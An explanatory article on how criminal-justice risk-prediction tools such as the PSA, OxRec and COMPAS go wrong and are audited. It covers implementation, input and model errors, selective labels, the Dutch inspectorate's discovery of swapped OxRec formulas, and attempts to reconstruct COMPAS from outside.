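# Automated auditing of risk-prediction algorithms and the role of human review

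## What it means for a prediction about one person to be wrong

A risk assessment tool is a formula or model that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate the chance of a future event, such as a new arrest, a missed court date or harm to a child. Judges consult these tools when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial (the bail decision) and when sentencing. Parole boards use them to decide when to release a prisoner, probation services to decide how closely to supervise someone, and child-protection agencies to screen reports of abuse and neglect. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) traces statistical models in American criminal justice back to the 1920s. By 2021, courts in 28 states used algorithms at sentencing, and a single bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), was used in places with more than 66 million inhabitants.

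Most of these tools are simple statistical formulas that assign a fixed number of points to each fact about a person. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one working criminal-justice tool built on advanced machine learning, a parole system in Pennsylvania. One likely reason such tools are rare is that machine learning helps most with rich data such as images or text, while a criminal record contains little more than age, past offences, pending charges and perhaps employment.

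### From facts to a decision

The developers of the PSA, one such tool, used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no events, to estimate how strongly each of nine facts is associated with missing court or a new arrest. They then rounded the results into points to make scoring easier, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019).

Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old man for a non-violent offence while another charge is pending. He has one earlier misdemeanor conviction and missed one court date in the past two years. For the risk of failure to appear, the scoring tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. His total is 4 points, and the tables convert a total of 3 or 4 into a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For the risk of a new arrest,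 which has a separate scale, the same facts give him 3, 1 and 1 points, and that total of 5 also converts into a score of 4.

The risk score is the number the tool gives a person. The risk category is the label that thresholds attach to that number (low, medium, high, or here a group from 1 to 6). In Multnomah County, Oregon, staff look up the man's two groups in a grid that gives a recommended level of supervision, from no reporting to weekly phone calls with perhaps a monthly visit. The judge then decides. In *Evidence to Move Forward*, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) followed 7,077 people whom the county had scored. In the lowest group, 14.5% missed court, compared with 35.3% in group 4, the man's group, and 43.2% in the highest group.

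### Four kinds of error

Suppose someone objects that the man's score is wrong. The objection can mean four different things, and each calls for a different comparison.

An implementation error occurs when the software computes something other than the tool's published or intended formula. Anyone who has the formula can check for this error as soon as the score appears. If the software gives the man any failure-to-appear total other than 4 points, it is wrong, whatever he does later. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and requires continuing quality checks on the software. Automation prevents occasional arithmetic errors, but it repeats a programming error in every case. In the Dutch probation service, swapped formulas went unnoticed for seven years.

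An input error is a recorded fact that is wrong, missing or defined differently from when the developers built the tool. A reviewer can find one on the day of the score, but only by checking the record against the court register, the birth certificate or the man's own account, because the software processes false records the same way as true ones. An error can change one score and not another. Suppose the missed hearing in fact took place more than two years ago. The man then loses one point on each scale. His failure-to-appear score stays at 4, because 3 points still convert to a 4, while his new-arrest score falls to 3. If a court had already dismissed the pending charge, his new-arrest score would fall to 2. Definitions can also cause errors because jurisdictions differ on which offences count as violent, and Multnomah County had a local working group draw up its own list.

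A model error is a gap between the score and the real rate of the event among people with the same recorded facts. A rate describes a group, so an evaluator cannot detect the gap from one case and has to wait for the outcomes of many similar people. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) describes an example from Bernalillo County, New Mexico, where an earlier study found virtually no correlation between the age items in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and defendants' later behavior. The PSA adds two points to the new-arrest score of anyone aged 22 or younger. If youth makes no difference to the outcome, those points overstate the risk of young defendants relative to older ones.

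A missed outcome occurs when a person does the opposite of what their risk category suggested, as when a "low risk" defendant disappears or a "high risk" one attends every hearing. Identifying one requires comparing the category with the person's own conduct after the case or follow-up period ends. A missed outcome can occur without any mistake, even when the facts, the formula and the probability are all correct.

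### A hundred people at 35%

If a tool correctly gives 100 people a 35% risk of reoffending, 35 of them reoffend and 65 do not. All 100 have the same score, so nobody can tell from the score which people will reoffend. Real data look much the same. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) reprints figures for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, an older tool that sorts violent offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 41 of the 116 people (35%) were violent again.

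More facts might divide the hundred people into groups with different risks. Fifty people at 10% and fifty at 60% would also produce 35 reoffenders, and a tool that could separate the two halves would be more useful, though 35% was correct for the facts used. In Multnomah County, 33.0% of men and 43.1% of women in group 4 missed court. The invented defendant therefore has a risk of 35% as a member of group 4 and 33% as a man in group 4. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, discusses this difficulty, usually called the reference class problem. A person's risk depends on which facts the analyst chooses to match on. Adding facts does not solve the problem, because the group of matching people shrinks until only the person in question is left.

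We also cannot tell from outcomes whether individuals' underlying risks differ from the group figure. Imrey and Dawid compare two imaginary populations. In one, every person has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. If we draw two people at random from either population, the chance is 0.36 that both reoffend, 0.48 that exactly one does, and 0.16 that neither does. Larger samples do not help distinguish the populations as long as each person supplies only one outcome. A doctor can observe the same patient over many periods to see whether they are prone to migraines or epileptic seizures, but a court cannot release the same person repeatedly from the same starting point.

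*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar position from computer science. It describes a hypothetical population in which half the people are certain to have an event and half are certain not to, but no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. The best estimate anyone can produce is then 50% for everybody, and no observation of outcomes will refute it.

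Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that the margins of error for individuals make such tools "virtually meaningless". For the fifth category of the violence guide, they put the group's risk between 27% and 44%, and an individual's between 3% and 91%. Imrey and Dawid show that the second range comes from misusing the formula. The critics applied it to a sample of one person, in which the proportion who reoffend can only be 0 or 1. The data contain no information about how individuals within a category differ, so they support no interval for individual risk. This rebuttal seems right, and it also shows that a score is a fact about a group, which a court applies to one of its members. A court that detains fewer people from low-risk groups and more from high-risk groups can reduce crime overall without knowing which individuals account for the reduction.

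One surprising outcome is weak evidence against a risk-prediction tool. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) suggests judging policies instead of single actions. It treats a good record over many past predictions as some reason to trust the next one, but not a guarantee that it will be right.

### Judging a tool by its record

Predictions can be counted as right or wrong only after someone sets a threshold for high risk. A false positive is then a person classified as high risk who does not have the event, and a false negative is a person classified as low risk who does. Suppose a tool gives 100 people a 35% risk, and 35 of them have the event. The estimate is equally correct wherever the agency sets the threshold, but the errors change. If the agency calls 35% "high risk", there are 65 false positives and no false negatives. If it calls 35% "low risk", there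 are 35 false negatives and no false positives.

The same trade-off appears in the violence guide's figures, which cover 618 people. A cutoff above the fifth category gives 94 false positives and 78 false negatives. Lowering the cutoff by one category gives 169 false positives and 37 false negatives. The choice between them depends on how one weighs locking up a harmless person against releasing a dangerous one, so no statistic can determine it.

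Calibration doesn't require a threshold. A tool is calibrated if about 20% of the people given a 20% risk go on to have the event, for example 10 out of 50. Dawid explains the idea with a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% forecast. He also shows that a calibrated forecast can be uninformative. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces 50% every evening is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help the public tell which days will be wet. In the New Mexico cases, 24% of defendants missed court, so a tool that gave every defendant a 24% risk would be calibrated without distinguishing between them.

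How well a tool ranks people is a separate matter, usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two people who reoffend scored 6 and 3, and three who do not scored 4, 2 and 1. The reoffender has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Doubling every score would not change the AUC, so a tool can rank people well and still exaggerate everyone's risk.

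Evaluators often measure only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Of the 50 studies in the review *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, 41 reported only the AUC, which measures ranking. The values are modest. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger independent studies. The PSA's failure-to-appear scale had an AUC of 0.633 in Multnomah County. This means that in 100 pairs of one person who missed court and one who did not, the scale gives the higher score to the person who missed court in about 63, counting a tie as half.

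### The outcomes that nobody sees

Checking whether a prediction was wrong requires knowing the outcome, and detention makes that impossible. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, the defendant cannot miss court, and nobody learns whether he would have. Researchers call this problem "selective labels" because outcomes are visible only for people whom judges chose to release. Auditors therefore cannot identify a false positive that led to detention, though a false negative may appear in an arrest report.

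The gap affects how tools are built as well as how they are evaluated. The PSA's developers collected 1.5 million cases but could use only about half, because in the others the person had stayed in detention or the data were incomplete, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on released people estimates the risk of people whom a human had already judged fit for release. The court has to assess a wider group. The people missing from the data include some with low risk scores. In Fulton County, Georgia, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research counted 13,965 people who spent the whole pretrial period in jail, and nearly 40% of the people in detention had one of the two lowest scores for missing court.

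It is unsafe to infer what detained people would have done from the outcomes of similar people who were released. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that a judge may have detained someone because of information missing from the data, so two people who look alike on file may differ. They describe a partial remedy for courts that assign cases more or less at random. Researchers take a lenient judge's cases and use the algorithm to select additional people to detain, until the detention rate equals that of a strict judge. They then compare crime under this set of decisions with crime under the strict judge's. Because the algorithm only removes people from the released group, every outcome needed for the comparison is on record. The method cannot test the effect of releasing people whom every judge detained.

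### Four ways to check

Two kinds of audit are automated. In a recomputation audit, an auditor rebuilds the tool from its specification, runs it on the same recorded facts and compares its scores with the original's. In a second-model audit, another predictive model flags the tool's predictions that are likely to be wrong, within provable limits.

The errors an auditor can find depend on the auditor's access to the tool. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: an auditor may see only case files and outcomes, may also see the predictions, may run the tool on cases of the auditor's choosing, or may read its code. They prove, under plausible assumptions, that a predictor may need to be far more complex to pass every efficient test by auditors who can run it than to pass those by auditors who see only its past predictions. They see this as a scientific reason to let auditors run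 the tools that courts use.

The other two kinds rely on people. In a case review, a person examines one prediction and may accept or depart from it. The reviewer can notice facts that the tool never receives, but can also be swayed by irrelevant ones. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after upset losses by the state university's football team. In institutional oversight, a body checks the tool, its software and its use as a whole, as New Mexico's courts did when they commissioned Severson and colleagues to test the PSA across the state. The researchers could use only 10,872 of the 53,268 cases they received, largely because jail release logs were missing, inconsistent or handwritten.

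## Dutch probation's OxRec: swapped formulas that went unnoticed for seven years

Three organisations run the Dutch probation service, and their main tasks include advising prosecutors, courts and prisons about suspects and offenders. From April 2018 until February 2026, their officers used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, when writing this advice. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined OxRec between January and October 2025, in its first investigation of algorithms, and published the results on 12 February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). According to the report, OxRec had not produced a single correct prediction since its introduction. The most serious fault the inspectorate found was that the software applied the formula for people who had been in prison to people who had not, and vice versa.

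### Thirteen answers, two formulas

An officer answers thirteen questions about the person: sex, age, length of detention, whether the current offence was violent, earlier violent offences, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol, drugs and mental health problems. OxRec returns the probability of any reoffending and of violent reoffending, each within one year and within two years. For any reoffending, a risk below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and above 50% as high. For violent reoffending, the boundaries are 10% and 30%.

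Officers had to complete OxRec for everyone they advised on, about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The software copied the percentage and the category into the advisory report. The client, the prosecutor and the judge receive that report, according to the entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

The weights for the answers come from *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison* (Fazel, Chang and colleagues, 2016), a study of people who left Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The study used the records of 37,100 of them to estimate how strongly each fact is associated with a new offence. Each answer's weight is a coefficient, a number that raises or lowers the person's total.

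Before adopting the tool, the Dutch probation services asked its developers to test it on Dutch records. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation who had not been in prison. The Swedish version predicted far too much reoffending. Within two years, 44% of the Dutch prisoners had reoffended, compared with 59% of the Swedish prisoners and only 28% of the Dutch probation group. The researchers kept the Swedish coefficients in their original proportions and adjusted two other quantities separately for each group. The Dutch version therefore has one set of formulas for people who have been detained and another for people who have not.

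For any reoffending within two years, both formulas have the same form:

risk = 1 − S^exp(k × (total − 0.039))

The total is the sum of the person's coefficients, and 0.039 is a constant that stands in for migration background, which is not an input in the Dutch version. S is the predicted share of people who will not reoffend when the expression in the inner brackets is zero. The factor k is below 1 and shrinks the effect of all the Swedish coefficients by the same proportion. For released prisoners, S is 0.4450 and k is 0.8604, while for everyone else S is 0.5612 and k is 0.7741. When the expression in the inner brackets is zero, the predicted risk is 55.5% by the prisoners' formula and 43.9% by the other.

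### Three faults in the software

The inspectorate compared the probation services' code with the published formulas and found that the software had swapped the two groups' formulas. It applied the prisoners' formula to people who had never been detained, which overstated their risk, and the other formula to long-term prisoners, which understated theirs.

The software also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in detention as not detained. For these people, this error cancelled out the swap, because the software put them in the non-detained group and then applied the formula meant for detainees, which was the correct one.

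The last fault was a mistyped or outdated number. In the formula for any reoffending, the published coefficient for drug misuse is 0.571, but the code used 0.512. People with a drug problem therefore scored slightly too low.

For example, an invented man has spent eight months in prison and misuses drugs, and his other answers add up to −0.5. Adding the drug coefficient of 0.571 brings his total to 0.071. Subtracting 0.039 leaves 0.032, and multiplying by 0.8604 gives 0.027, whose exponential is 1.028. Raising 0.4450 to that power gives 0.435, so his risk of reoffending within two years is 56.5%, which is high.

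The software started from 0.512, which makes the total 0.012. It then used the formula for people who had not been detained. Subtracting 0.039 leaves −0.027, multiplying by 0.7741 gives −0.021, and the exponential of that is 0.979. Raising 0.5612 to this power gives 0.568, so the officer would have seen a risk of 43.2% (1 − 0.568) and the label "medium".

Nearly all of the 13-point gap comes from the swap. The right formula with the wrong drug coefficient gives 54.7%, which is still high. The calculation holds the man's other answers at −0.5 throughout, although the published formula for people outside prison has no term for length of detention. If he had served four months instead of eight, the first two faults would have cancelled each other out and the software would have given him 54.7%.

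For people on probation who had never been detained, the software instead overestimated the risk. If such a person has no drug problem and a total of −0.6, the correct risk is 29.7%, just inside the low category, but the software gave 37.3%, which is medium.

### Faults of method

The inspectorate also criticised choices that the developers and the probation services had made knowingly. The Dutch version omits two factors used in the Swedish model, migration background and severe mental illness such as psychosis. The services left out migration background because using it would discriminate directly by ethnicity. Severe mental illness was left out because it was missing from the Dutch data.

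For migration background, the Dutch formula applies 30.75% of the Swedish coefficient to every person, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. The coefficient for any reoffending is −0.1275, since migrants in the Swedish data reoffended somewhat less than others with similar records, and 30.75% of it is the 0.039 in the formula above. This average is right for the population as a whole, but it is wrong for every individual because a person either has a migration background or does not. That probably explains how the inspectorate could find that every prediction was off, even where the software faults cancelled. The error is small, at about one percentage point for someone without a migration background and with a risk of around 55%.

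Leaving out severe mental illness matters more for the people who have it. OxRec assumes that no one does and gives officers no field to enter it, so the tool understates the risk of a person with psychosis. Fazel and colleagues list this omission only for the violent-reoffending formulas.

The developers also defend their approach by arguing that filling in a missing fact with the same value for everyone adds a constant to every total, which makes no difference once the baseline has been re-estimated. That is true of the average prediction across the group, but the inspectorate's objection concerns individuals. All the coefficients were estimated together, so removing one fact properly means estimating the others again. The developers had decided against that step because they wanted to validate an existing tool, and because the simpler adjustment already brought predicted and observed totals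 into line. Their argument is a better justification for using the tool to describe a population than for printing a percentage in one defendant's file.

The definitions for eleven of the thirteen questions had also changed. In Sweden a person counted as employed after at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also count voluntary work and caring for one's own children. For alcohol, the Swedish study used clinical diagnoses, while the Dutch validation used a routine question about whether the person drank a lot. An officer can answer truthfully and still enter a value that OxRec's coefficient was not meant for, which is an input error in the sense used earlier. Fazel and colleagues thought the changed definitions might be one reason the tool ranked people less well in the Netherlands, where its AUC for violent reoffending among prisoners was 0.68, compared with 0.76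 in a Swedish test sample. They recommended more precise definitions for future use.

The Swedish data cover only prisoners, and by 2025 the data were 16 to 24 years old. Dutch officers applied the tool to suspects who had not yet been convicted. The inspectorate pointed out that the probation services had been collecting their own records since 2018 and could have retrained OxRec on them, but never did.

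OxRec may also discriminate. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that its neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The probation services replied that OxRec includes no question about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score shifts the probability by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectorate countered that, under the standards of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an agency may use such a proxy only if it substantially improves the predictions, which a factor with minimal impact can hardly do. Income raises the same problem, and nobody had measured how much it contributes. Recomputing the scores would not have exposed either problem, because software can apply a discriminatory formula correctly.

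### Recomputing every possible score

The inspectorate's work on the software is a clear example of a recomputation audit. The inspectorate could read the code, which is the deepest of the four levels of access that Dwork and colleagues distinguish. Its staff also read the functional design, which sets out what the programmers were supposed to build, and the version history, which records every change to the code. These documents showed that the three faults had been there since 2018.

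To measure how much the faults mattered, the inspectorate generated a record for every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. It calculated two risks for each record. The first followed the published studies, with the correct coefficients and the Dutch adjustments. The second reproduced what the probation software did, including the swap, the wrong coefficient and the two missing facts. The inspectorate then converted both risks into categories and counted the records where the categories differed.

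This kind of audit needs no personal data or reoffending outcomes, so an auditor can run it before anyone uses the tool and avoid the problem of selective labels. It works well for OxRec because the questions have few possible answers and the developers had published the formulas. But it can only show whether the tool matches the intended formula. Even a perfect match would not have resolved the problems with the Swedish coefficients, the changed definitions and the age of the data.

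| Result across all combinations | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Probability too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average understatement | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overstatement | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The largest errors exceeded 15 percentage points for any reoffending but reached only about 5 for violent reoffending, because the two swapped formulas give more similar results for violent reoffending. When the inner brackets equal zero, the prisoners' formula gives a two-year risk of violent reoffending of 21.9% and the other formula gives 18.3%. This gap is under 4 points, compared with almost 12 for any reoffending.

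### How many people had the wrong category?

The inspectorate wrote that OxRec would have given a different category in about 21% of cases if the services had applied it as intended. It describes a simulation with one record for each combination of answers and mentions no weighting by how often each combination occurs in practice, so common and rare profiles count equally. The 21% is therefore a share of possible profiles, and the share of real people could be higher or lower.

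The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. In the sample that Fazel and colleagues used for the Dutch validation, 6,938 of the 9,072 prisoners had served less than six months, and for them the first two faults cancelled out. They made up about 45% of the full sample of 15,401 people. Another 41% had not been in prison, so the swap would have raised their scores, and 13% had served six months or more, so it would have lowered theirs. If the caseload since 2018 has been similar, the swap overstated risk about three times as often as it understated it. The other software fault and the omission of severe mental illness both lower scores, so the overall balance is unclear. Most of the wrong scores in the simulation were too low, but that may not be true of the people whom the officers assessed.

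The 21% also combines software errors with the effects of a design choice. The inspectorate's benchmark included migration background and severe mental illness, which the developers had deliberately left out of the Dutch formulas. Some of the wrong categories must therefore come from that choice and would have occurred even with flawless software, but the published figures do not show how many.

In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the inspectorate said that the risk had been wrong in approximately a quarter of recommendations. This may be 21% rounded up, or it may be the share with at least one wrong category, since each recommendation carries a general and a violent risk category. The general category was wrong for 21.2% of answer combinations and the violent one for 5.8%, so between 21% and 27% had at least one wrong category. Under either reading,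 the figure doesn't show how many recommendations were wrong, because the inspectorate counted combinations of answers and did not look at any actual advice.

### Why the officers did not notice

OxRec was intended only to inform probation officers' decisions. Officers first use a structured questionnaire called the RISC to gather information about a person's housing, work, debts, relationships and attitudes. They then complete OxRec, compare its result with their own assessment, and may depart from it if they give reasons. The procedure therefore called for an officer to review every score in light of the individual case.

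In 2023 and 2024, the officers' final judgment matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. (This figure is unrelated to the 78.8% in the table.) The match alone does not prove automation bias, because officers and software use many of the same facts and would often agree anyway. The inspectorate accepted that it could not establish what the officers would have concluded without the tool. It cited a 2021 study by the university VU Amsterdam, which found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history influenced the final judgment most. For judgments about violent reoffending, OxRec was the most important factor. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the tool was not decisive.

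The training material gives stronger grounds for concern. An internal podcast told officers that their own judgment was about as reliable as tossing a coin. For cases where OxRec rated a person as low risk and the officer thought medium, it suggested checking whether the percentage was one or two points from the boundary and adjusting the professional judgment accordingly. This advice treated a difference of a point or two as meaningful, but the average error in the general score was about five points in the inspectorate's simulation.

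The order of steps in the software also encouraged officers to stay close to OxRec's result, which appeared immediately before they had to give their final judgment. Of the five officers the inspectorate interviewed, some said that they gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment, that it left them with less to think through and justify, and that it could settle doubtful cases. Others said that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could certainly depart from the tool. Five interviews are too few to establish how common either attitude was.

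The developers had published OxRec's formulas and coefficients, but the probation software did not display them, so even a sceptical officer could not see which answers had pushed a score up or down. By contrast, the three tools that the services use for male sex offenders award whole points for each answer, and officers can see the points and add them up. The inspectorate found no errors in the software for these tools, but noted that it does not calculate the combined score that the manuals require when officers use more than one of them. Officers' agreement with these tools was even higher, at 82.1%, so seeing the arithmetic evidently does not make officers depart from a tool more often.

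A swapped formula is also very hard to spot from a single case. A 43% risk for a drug user leaving prison, for example, looks reasonable. To notice the problem, an officer would have had to compare two people with the same answers, one long detained and one never detained, and wonder why the second scored higher. Officers could not learn of the error from experience either, because they often never find out whether the people they assessed reoffended.

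The evidence was easier to find in the caseload as a whole. A 78% match means that officers disagreed with OxRec more than 9,000 times a year. If someone had sorted those disagreements by detention status, they might have seen that officers rated long-term prisoners higher than the tool did and people on probation lower. In the 2019 validation, very few people outside prison had a predicted risk above 50%, so the number of high scores for that group in the caseload would have been suspiciously large. The inspectorate's report describes no such check by the probation services.

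Waarmaarraar's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering* reports Arjen Schmidt of the inspectorate's explanation that nobody checked the systems and the organisation lacked the expertise to use them responsibly. No person or body was in charge of the algorithms. The existing knowledge was scattered across the three organisations, whose directors made decisions jointly, based on occasional advice. The software had too few tests to catch the mistake. Two would have been enough, one for a long-term prisoner and one for a person who had never been detained, with the expected results calculated by hand from the formula.

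### Consequences and repair

The inspectorate did not investigate how the wrong scores affected the officers' advice, or how prosecutors and judges responded to that advice. It found 97 published judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, and all of them refer to the estimate for any reoffending. Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, and a mention does not show that the score affected the sentence. It is unknown whether anyone spent longer in prison, or left too early, because of the swap.

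State Secretary Rutte responded for the government in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). He regretted the wrong categories but wrote that it was impossible to tell afterwards whether they had changed the advice, because nobody can reconstruct the officer's judgment.

This is fair for the advice, but the scores could be recalculated if the services still have the answers that officers entered. Running those answers through the correct formula would identify the people whose category was wrong. The services could then count how many of those cases had a final judgment from the officer that matched the wrong category. A match would not prove that the score caused the judgment, but the check would narrow 43,500 cases a year to those worth reopening. Neither the inspectorate nor the state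 secretary mentions a plan to do this.

The inspectorate told the directors of the three organisations about its first findings in July 2025. It considered it logical for them to repair all the faults as soon as possible or, if they could not, to suspend OxRec. The organisations warned that suspending it would seriously disrupt their work. They corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025 and suspended the tool on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The ministry said that suspending it responsibly had required careful preparation.

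Correcting the swap could itself have introduced errors. Rutte wrote that the services had also made some other changes, but did not say which. If they left the six-month rule in place, that fault, harmless for seven years, would have begun giving short-term prisoners the formula for people who had not been detained. The invented man with a four-month sentence would have dropped from 54.7% (high) to 43.2% (medium). Three-quarters of released prisoners in the 2011–2012 sample had served terms that short, so among released prisoners a partial repair would have put more people on the wrong formula than the original swap did. That is a good reason to follow the inspectorate's recommendation to verify the software again after every change.

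Jessica Westerik, a director of Reclassering Nederland who spoke for the three organisations, called the conclusions confronting and valuable. She said she could imagine that they raised doubts about the services' algorithms, as ANP reported in *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*. During the suspension, officers still assess the risk of reoffending, using the structured questionnaire and their own judgment, with a second officer or a peer review as a safeguard. The tools for sex offenders remain in use.

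The services intend to bring OxRec back because they and the ministry believe it makes advice more consistent and efficient. Under the February 2026 plan, they must first verify all of the software. They have also commissioned a data protection assessment and are investigating whether the neighbourhood and income questions discriminate. They are also examining whether the EU's AI Act applies to OxRec, as the inspectorate believes it does. Rutte expected parliament to receive an update on these repairs in autumn 2026.

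## COMPAS: auditing a secret formula from the outside

The Dutch inspectorate found OxRec's swapped formulas by comparing the software with a published specification, but most auditors of COMPAS have had neither the code nor the full formula. Courts, jails and parole boards in the United States use COMPAS, which stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, owns the tool. Its questionnaire has 137 items. The person being assessed answers some of them, and an evaluator fills in the rest from records or by judgment. The software calculates several raw scores and converts each into a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores from a reference population.

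### Error rates in Broward County

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. The sheriff's office released the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people, and the journalists kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched names and birth dates to criminal records and looked for new offences in the two years after the score. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more (medium or high) as a prediction of reoffending.

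Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black and 48% of white defendants had a low score. The developer, equivant, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that the scores are equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own counts partly support this. Of the people with medium or high scores, 63% of black and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures can be right because recorded reoffending was more common among black defendants (51%, against 39%), so more of them had high scores, including more of those who did not reoffend.

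Neither set of figures shows that any particular score was wrong. The 805 people were 37% of the 2,174 black defendants with medium or high scores. If COMPAS had correctly given each of the 2,174 a 63% risk, about the same number would still not have reoffended. Some of the 805 scores may have been based on a false record or a faulty calculation, but auditors cannot tell which ones from error rates.

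### Working out what age contributes

To check an individual score, an auditor needs to know how the tool produced it. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula includes factors such as education and employment but withheld the calculations, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to infer parts of the formula from ProPublica's raw data and the county clerk's court records.

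They started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the form of the violent-reoffending score without the weights:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subscales, each combining several questionnaire items. From public records, Rudin and colleagues could work out eight of the nine items on violence and three of the five on noncompliance, but none of the twelve on vocation and education. For the score that covers any reoffending, they could work out all four items on criminal involvement but none of the ten on substance abuse.

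They got around the missing items by looking at the lowest score at each age. A 30-year-old who has a steady job and no drug problem, and has just been arrested for the first time, gets the minimum on every subscale. Only age then affects the score, and no other 30-year-old can score lower. If the data contain at least one such person at nearly every age, the lowest scores show how age affects the score, even though the auditor never sees most of the questionnaire.

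Rudin and colleagues could confirm that such people existed only by checking the items they had data on. The lowest scores formed a smooth line across ages, and at many ages several people shared exactly the same lowest score, which suggested that the assumption also held for the other items.

That line fell steeply for young adults and then flattened, though under the guide's formula it should have been straight. The researchers estimate that ageing from 18 to 21 lowers the raw violent score by about 0.6, while ageing from 50 to 60 lowers it by less than 0.3.

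They then subtracted the age part from each person's score and tried, with little success, to explain the remainder from criminal records, using a linear model and three machine-learning methods. For the general score, the best model's typical error was about 0.51, roughly the difference that nine years of age makes for someone under 33. The reconstruction is therefore far too rough to recompute anyone's result.

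The minimum raw score for each age allows one narrow check on individuals, because nobody should score well below the minimum for their recorded age. On each of the two scores, fewer than ten people did, and Rudin and colleagues concluded that their ages were probably wrong in the data.

### Long records and low scores

Rudin and colleagues also searched for people whose scores looked too low for their criminal history. They list 17 people, under invented names, who had serious earlier charges and violence scores between 1 and 4. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a score of 1. Another, who had been charged with first-degree murder, had a score of 2.

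They argue that a long record should make such scores impossible unless someone entered the record wrongly or left it out. According to the guide, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score, and the effect of age levels off in later life.

This inference has gaps. The researchers estimate that the minimum violent score is about 2.4 points lower for a 55-year-old than for an 18-year-old. An older person with a long record can therefore still have a low total, and the list does not give anyone's age. The researchers also found that criminal history explained little of the violent score. If the formula does give past offences little weight, it will produce low scores for people with long records even if the data and software contain no mistakes. Such a formula might understate their risk, but that would be an error in the model.

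The audit's own records may also have been wrong. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% were linked to the wrong criminal record because of incorrect names or birth dates. At that rate, about 440 of the 11,757 people scored before trial would have the wrong record, more than enough to account for 17 strange cases.

An odd score in Broward County could therefore come from a mistyped form, a software fault, a mismatched record or a formula working as designed. An auditor would need the completed questionnaire and the formula to tell which, and Rudin and colleagues had neither. Later conduct can't establish whether a score was wrong either. Six of the 17 people on the list had new charges, and only one of them had a new violent charge, but anyone who spent the following years in prison had little opportunity to collect new charges.

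The search is also limited to scores that look too low. Many people had scores that looked too high, but Rudin and colleagues did not treat these as likely errors, because an item they could not see, such as drug use or unemployment, might have raised the score. Their method is therefore least useful to people the tool may have wrongly rated dangerous.

### The developer's response

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe replied in the same journal that the guide's equation was "clearly informal" and that a text for practitioners did not need to discuss how the company transforms variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer their reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza's remarks do not dispute the curve, and they suggest that the reconstruction was right about age and that the published equation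 was incomplete.

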